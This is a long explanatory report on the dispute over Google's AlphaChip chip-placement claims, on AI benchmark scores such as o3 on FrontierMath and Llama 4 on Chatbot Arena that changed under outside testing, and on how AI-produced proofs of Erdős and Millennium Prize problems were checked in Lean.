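According to press reports that Markov cites, Google asked some of its own researchers to check the results, and they disputed them well before the paper went to *Nature*. Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who had reviewed the work, and several colleagues then wrote a critique, *Stronger Baselines*. It concerned simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that Google's paper claimed to beat. An annealing program makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one.

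The version of simulated annealing in Google's paper could swap, shift or mirror macros. Chatterjee's group also let it move macros longer distances, and reported that it then reached a lower proxy cost than reinforcement learning in less time. The group also tested methods on 17 public circuits from IBM, and on one of them Google's method needed 60% more wire than RePlAce.

Google declined to publish the critique and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued under California's whistleblower laws, alleging fraud. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean quote a Google committee's finding that the critique's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say the committee received simple scripts that let reinforcement learning beat the improved annealing. They also quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said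 he had no evidence of it. The two sides settled in 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the TPU blocks, because the blocks and the committee's tests are confidential. But an outside group in San Diego was able to repeat the tests on IBM's circuits.

### The replication and the re-evaluation

Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written the article that introduced it there. He had also led the development of RePlAce. He therefore knew the subject well but had a stake in the result.

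In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's published code. Besides the IBM circuits, they used three newer public designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, which have 133, 220 and 324 macros. They had to work out what Google's compiled functions did. A human designer from IBM, a commercial program from the software company Cadence, and simulated annealing all produced better layouts overall than Google's code. On one version of MemPool Group, Google's code took 81 hours to place the macros, while the Cadence program placed the macros and all the cells in 1.3 hours.

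The group also found that the proxy cost poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. Its rank correlation with total timing violations was only 0.05, on a scale where 1 means both measures rank the layouts identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies can still work, since language models learn a great deal from guessing the next word. Weak proxies can work, but relying on one makes it more important to measure the finished layout.

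When Kahng presented the results in March 2023, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that some experts did not want to speak openly because Google has so much influence over research resources. But Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a preprint in June 2023 that combined *Stronger Baselines* with the San Diego results and concluded that the integrity of the *Nature* paper was "substantially undermined". In a later version, he added that no reinforcement-learning method had finished in the top five of an open placement contest in 2023.

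Markov ran no new experiments, and his sources were less independent than he suggested. Goldie and colleagues say he was a co-author of *Stronger Baselines* and did not disclose it. They also object that he had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, but his preprint mentions that job and discloses that Kahng had supervised his doctorate. Markov suspected that Google had tested the system on designs too similar to its training data, but he could not check this without the data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published his article in its magazine in November 2024. It has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating the article's disclosures.

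### Nature's investigation

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note warning that the paper's performance claims "have been called into question". Kahng retracted his introductory article at about the same time, because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. Goldie and colleagues say a senior *Nature* editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the authors.

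The addendum named the system AlphaChip and described some of the missing steps, including the use of positions from commercial software. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also announced the release of a pre-trained version of the network. But Markov's *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) objected that the addendum's new result was for another confidential TPU block. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Without such results, he said, "People cannot say the claims are wrong", but nobody had been able to verify the claims either.

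*Nature*'s decision is good evidence against fraud, but much weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than other chip-design methods. A paper can report its experiments accurately and still compare a new method with weak versions of the old ones.

### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues published their full reply in November 2024. They objected mainly that the San Diego group had not run the method in the *Nature* paper. They compared this to evaluating AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by testing a version that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego group answered most of the objections in a second study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an engineering journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

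| Google's objection to the 2023 test | Critics' answer at the time | Change in the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped pre-training | Google's instructions said that training from scratch worked as well, and it had released no training data | Used Google's own model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16 | Google researchers had recommended the eight-GPU set-up in 2022 | 256 processes, still with 8 GPUs |
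| It stopped training too early | Its training curve for Ariane matched one from Google's engineers | Up to twice as many rounds of training, and repeated attempts after failures |
| Its designs used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | The wire-length estimate works at any scale | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google |
| It rewrote parts of Google's code | Google had supplied those parts only in compiled form | Scored every layout with Google's own program |
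| It did not share the circuit files needed to repeat its main results | The 12-nanometre files contained a manufacturer's secrets | Published its code, scripts and data |

The first objection was correct and important, because Google's paper had reported that on Ariane an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. But the San Diego group had followed Google's instructions, so Google bears much of the blame for the missing pre-training.

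The reply also defends AlphaChip with an internal test. In May 2020, Google compared it with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layout ranked above one commercial program's on 13 blocks and below it on 4. It ranked above the other program's on 15 blocks and below it on 1, and the remaining comparisons were ties. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. The test was well designed, but Google did not publish the layouts or their measurements. The authors say that software licences forbid public comparisons. That explanation is weaker now, because Cadence has allowed the San Diego group to publish the scripts behind the group's own comparison.

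Google also used AlphaChip in real products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in a later TPU called Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion processors. They add that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own use. Markov speculated that Google might be using inferior layouts in less critical places to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs matter far more to Google than a paper does, and Markov offered no evidence for it. Production use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that Cadence's program or a better version of annealing would have done worse.

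### The test with Google's own model

The 2025 study covers the three modern designs in three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases. The team used commercial software to complete each layout, including all the wiring, then measured the result. The table shows how often each rival did better than the pre-trained AlphaChip.

| Rival | Shorter wiring than AlphaChip | Smaller total timing violations than AlphaChip |
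|---|---|---|
| Cadence's program | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

AlphaChip did about as well as annealing on timing. (The study's text lists six wins for AlphaChip in that comparison, but the published figures contain five.) It did clearly worse than the human experts and the Cadence program, and it took a lot of computing time. On one version of BlackParrot, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors, while annealing used 896 and the Cadence program fewer than three.

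Google was right that pre-training can matter a great deal. On the same version of BlackParrot, it shortened AlphaChip's wiring by 31%, so the 2023 test had probably understated what the method could do. But the wiring in the Cadence layout was another 30% shorter. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed completely. The pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing found a slightly better layout in 10 hours. Google has said that it uses AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

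The San Diego group probably did not run AlphaChip badly this time, because its run on Google's public version of Ariane achieved a better proxy cost (0.761) than Google's published run (0.787). Annealing did better than both, at 0.750.

The study also weakened one of the critics' charges. In 2023 the group had found that starting positions from commercial software improved some results by 7–10%, and Markov considered it serious that the *Nature* paper did not mention them. In the new test the starting positions made almost no difference, which agrees with an experiment that Goldie and colleagues ran on a TPU block. The *Nature* paper should have mentioned the positions, but they do not explain its results.

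Cheng and colleagues had criticised AlphaChip before and were not neutral, but other academics and one of the journal's reviewers independently reproduced their annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims by anyone outside Google. Commercial developers also remain unconvinced. Thomas Andersen of Synopsys, which competes with Google's free software, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core chip-design programs had not really worked.

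### What only Google can settle

The remaining disagreement is about TPUs. AlphaChip could be the best method for Google's blocks and still perform worse than other methods on public designs. Markov notes that TPU blocks seem to be less densely packed than many commercial chips, and that pre-training may help most when engineers revise a design the network has already seen. If so, Google's internal results and the San Diego results could both be correct, but the general claim in *Nature* would still be too strong.

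Outsiders also cannot tell how good the human layouts in the original paper were, whether any training blocks closely resembled the test blocks, or why Google's committee and Chatterjee's group got opposite results. Google could answer most of these questions by letting an independent engineer run AlphaChip, the improved annealing and a current commercial program on the same TPU blocks. The engineer could publish the scores without revealing the designs.

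## AI benchmark scores that changed under outside testing

Companies that build AI models usually advertise them with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Google kept its best evidence for AlphaChip confidential, but outsiders can often run a benchmark themselves once a model is on sale. In April 2025 they did so in two prominent cases, testing OpenAI's o3 on a mathematics test and Meta's Llama 4 on a popularity ranking. Both models did much worse than the companies had announced, though neither company had made up its score. A year later, scores on the same mathematics test rose sharply after a review found errors in 42% of its problems.

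### How a score is produced

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how a model is tested. The model works on one problem at a time and can run its own Python code. It may use up to a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It then submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the percentage of problems solved, with no partial credit.

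Small decisions about how to run a test affect the score. Epoch counts a problem as unsolved if the connection to the model keeps failing, which happened on 10 of 290 problems for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because newer models kept reaching it. Chance also affects the score, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a model that solves about half of 290 problems.

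Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. A statistical method turns millions of votes into ratings. Leaving ties aside, the ratings predict how often one model beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

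### True scores that mislead

A benchmark score can be accurate and still overstate what a model can do. One cause is contamination, where test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data to a question it could not otherwise solve. Developers train models on much of the public web, so this can happen by accident.

A developer can also let the model use far more computing power during the test than customers will pay for, by having it reason longer or try each problem many times and choose the most common answer. Or the developer can test a special version of the model and release a different one.

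The last cause is reporting only the best of many tries. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has an even chance of answering each one correctly. It should score about 50, and its chance of scoring 58 or more is about 6.7%. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run reaches 58 is

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50

A developer that reports only the best of ten runs has an even chance of reporting 58 or more for a model whose true score is 50. The same is true if it tests ten equally capable versions and reports only the best score. A reader who sees that one score cannot tell that there were nine others.

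### o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the model scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the benchmark. On the day of the announcement, the public also learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

The details came out in January, when Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch's contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI as its sponsor without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November but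 did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

This gave people a reason to suspect contamination, but it was not evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. The late disclosure mattered mainly because readers had assumed the test was independent of the company that set the record.

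OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch published its own results on 18 April, and the released model scored only about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Mark Chen of OpenAI had said at the launch that o3 passed 25% with aggressive test-time compute settings. The December claim was therefore accurate about the system OpenAI had tested, but it misled people who assumed they would be able to buy that system.

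Epoch suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used better software around the model, gave it more computing power, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used an older set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a newer set of 290. This difference cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's score of 25.2% on the older set means o3 solved about 45 problems. If all 45 were in the newer set and o3 solved nothing else there, it would still have scored about 15.5%, more than Epoch measured.

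The model itself had also changed. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December on its benchmark of visual puzzles, confirmed that the released model was different and used less computing power at every available setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released model also did significantly worse on the foundation's puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI has separated the effects of the new model and the reduced computing power.

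### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in the same month, and one of them, Maverick, went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that researchers then found in Meta's fine print that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". The Maverick that Meta offered for download was a different model.

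Within two days of the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and that it would change its own rules, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

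Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, despite its headline, that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta used the ranking to promote a model that had not achieved it. This claim was more clearly inflated than the one about o3, since Chen had at least mentioned the extra computing when he announced o3's score.

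### The study of the leaderboard

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger criticism of Chatbot Arena, based on an analysis of 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and they began the study because one of these models seemed to appear in too few contests.

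*The Leaderboard Illusion* sampled contests between January and March 2025 and found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers could see the scores and publish only the version they chose. When the NeurIPS conference published the paper, the revised abstract kept the figure of 27 but attributed it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

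The team entered the same model twice under different names to measure how much a second try could help. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was only noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores exploits that noise. LMArena's better objection was that the study's simulations depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The study also describes the simulations inconsistently. One passage puts the gain from ten versions at about 100 points, and another puts the gain from twenty at about 50, although more tries should produce a larger gain.

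LMArena estimates that a developer that tests 50 versions of a model gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain is plausible if the versions are equally good. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a random error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high.

LMArena concluded that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But "best" means the model that visitors to the site prefer, and in the case of Llama 4, that version had just proved very different from the one the company released. Singh and colleagues also found that a small model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, when 70% of its fine-tuning data came from the Arena, compared with 23.5% when none did. The model improved little on other tasks.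 LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment suggests that developers can train for the Arena in particular, but it does not measure how much they had done so.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

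### What has changed since

In its reply to the study, LMArena said it planned to label a rating "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the benefit of luck, but it would not stop a developer from testing many versions and picking the one that best suits the Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues had wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal in its reply.

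Epoch AI's main remedy was to hold out a set of test questions that the developer cannot train on because it does not have the answers. GPT-5.4 Pro's results in Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* show how much such a test can reveal.

| FrontierMath problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
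| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

Contamination would make a model do better on the problems in the middle column. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those in Tiers 1–3 but not in Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a gap would have to reach about 15 points before it was unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI could also read the text of those 53 problems, so its staff could in principle have solved them.

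Newly written tasks are a stronger check, because they did not exist when the developer gathered its training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, compares scores on older and newer tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on flaws from the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain all of the drop. OpenAI deserves credit for running the second test, but it put the 100% in the opening paragraph and the 39.0% in a table near the end. There it also noted that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of the model's computing settings.

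Keeping a test secret also means that fewer people can find its mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned about the risks of relying on private organisations that conceal how they evaluate models. FrontierMath later became an example. Epoch AI had originally estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final count was higher, with Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listing 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of 350.

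The corrections changed scores more than any of the disputes over o3 had. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, but The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 82% and 59% on the corrected problems. Many answers that the grading software had marked wrong must have been right. Epoch AI had pooled more than 100 runs of GPT-5 and other systems and estimated, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, that even together they would solve fewer than 70% of the problems. Faulty problems probably explain part of that ceiling. Both of o3's scores also came from the uncorrected test, so they may have understated its ability, although the gap between them remains.

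The models' ranking hardly changed, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old test was therefore still useful for comparing their mathematical ability, but a poor measure of how good each one was.

Epoch's newest benchmark avoids several of these flaws by using unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to produce a machine-checked proof, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, all after the training cutoff of every model tested. These rules deal with contamination, unlimited computing and repeated tries. They don't guarantee that customers will get the same model, and they work only in fields where a computer can check the answer.

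### When the doubters were wrong

By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, and Astra had solved 97.6% of Tier 4. Few people had expected this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, had an interest in the answer because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he also scored his own forecasts and found that most of his misses were too low.

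| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
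| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well.

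He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, when the test still contained its errors, and the 94% almost certainly refers to the corrected version. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from fixing the test. His forecast was still too low, because models had scored above 32% on the old version a year before his deadline.

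Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. The survey listed the FrontierMath record as 2% before o3 and 24% after it. Anyone who had dismissed the 24% as hype would probably have guessed far too low. OpenAI's December score overstated the performance of the model it later sold, but it was a good indication of what models would do within the year.

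The largest misjudgement was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

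## AI claims in mathematics

In October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, its vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, wrongly announced a mathematical breakthrough. He wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems Erdős posed, replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025).

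GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explained that Bloom lists a problem as "open" if he personally does not know of a paper that solves it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

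Bloom objected "right away", according to The Decoder. The press had reported the story by Monday 20 October, and Weil had deleted his post by that Wednesday. Bloom could correct Weil quickly because the papers were public, so he needed no access to GPT-5 or OpenAI's records.

The search was still useful, because the person who maintains the list had not known about those papers. But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, published in *Bloomberg*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". One false post was not enough to support that conclusion, and within a year OpenAI's models had solved problems that were still open.

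One way to avoid Weil's mistake is to test AI on problems whose solutions are unpublished. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems that they had solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI claimed to have solved six. Anthropic (2026), its competitor, welcomed the test but cautioned that the details of how the problems were solved "matter a lot".

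### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If the points form a suitable square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Mathematicians believed no arrangement could do much better. They expected the maximum to stay below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε, once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ greater than zero, which OpenAI called a "polynomial improvement".

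This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the result before the announcement. Nine of them, including Bloom, published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, also names three sets of earlier researchers whose ideas the argument relies on. OpenAI had approached these mathematicians, so the review was commissioned, but any specialist can check their proof for mistakes.

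One of the nine, Daniel Litt, called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Several of the experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have taught mathematicians more than a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, on why people had missed the counterexample. He said that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

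### How a computer checks a proof

Nine experts cannot check every proof that AI systems now produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Machine checking saves most of this work. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Each step must follow by a fixed rule of logic from an axiom or from something already proved. A small core program tests every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

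Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until recently. AI systems can now do most of this work. Checking a proof is usually much easier than writing one, but some proofs are enormous. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and an outside mathematician needed a machine with 96 processor cores to check it.

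On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) described three quick reasons to reject a claimed proof: the file does not compile, it assumes extra axioms, or it changes the statement of the theorem. Lean can detect the first two by itself. To detect the third, a person usually has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the headline claim.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless formal version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, records several subtler mistakes that its contributors have found.

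| Formal statement | Flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Allows zero | False, so no valid proof can exist |
| Navier–Stokes | Accepts either "always smooth" or "can break down" | True whatever fluids do |
| P versus NP | Counted every yes-or-no problem as part of NP | P ≠ NP would be easy to prove |
| Hodge conjecture | Uses a definition that leaves every shape without points | True, but about nothing |
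| Yang–Mills existence | Does not tie the theory to relativity | A two-dimensional toy model satisfies it |

The mistake about Fermat is harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. The other four mistakes are dangerous because they make the theorem easier to prove than the real one, and Lean would accept the easier proof.

A formal proof can also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean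 code.

### The force in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, under an outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

∇·u = 0

The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, gives four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats at regular intervals.

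On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof of C and D, which solves the problem by showing that the equations can break down. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

A human checker most needs to look for the word "smooth" before "force" in the statement. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains why. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, add up the terms on the left of the first equation, and call the total f. The equation then holds automatically, but f may not be smooth. In a toy example with a single speed, u = 1/(1 − t), the speed becomes infinite at t = 1. The force is the speed's rate of change, 1/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite at t = 1, so it isn't smooth.

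If the law is du/dt = f, then f = 1/(1 − t)²

If the law is du/dt = u² + f, then f = 0

Under the first law, the speed becomes infinite only because the force does. Under the second, the speed drives its own growth through the u² term, so no force is needed. In the real equations, (u·∇)u plays a similar role, but viscosity works against it.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes long and thin. Let τ be the time left before the breakdown and h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The vortex core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), so its volume shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h). Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The energy of the core depends on volume times speed squared:

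τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

This shrinks to zero, so the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite. By itself, though, the vortex would need an infinite force in the ring around its core. The proof adds a sequence of small pulses there, and their motion cancels the infinite part. The remaining force stays smooth through the moment of breakdown.

A checker therefore has to confirm that the Lean statement requires the force to be smooth at that moment too. If it required smoothness only before that moment, defining f as the total would be enough to prove the theorem, and the theorem would be almost worthless. OpenAI's public collection of the Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains the statements of C and D and instructions for checking the proofs independently.

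The result did not establish that a fluid with no outside force can break down. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize, and The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, took this as a sign that the company doubted that its proof met the prize's criteria. That inference was weak, because statement C explicitly allows a smooth force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made heavy use of AI to prove that breakdown can occur without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that their proof also has a Lean version. Neither result means that real water can move infinitely fast, because the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules.

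### The Yang–Mills committee

The statement proved in OpenAI's next major result was harder to match to the headline. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof of existence, which is half of the problem.

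OpenAI took its proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory to a group of physicists and mathematicians, who formed a committee of five under the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It took the committee about a month to confirm that the theory's existence is proved.

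The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean could not have detected this.

The committee itself drew criticism for withholding the proof during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is useful because readers then receive the proof with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they decided that the group applying the rules should not also set them, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material with each item marked as unassessed.

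### Novelty, credit and human help

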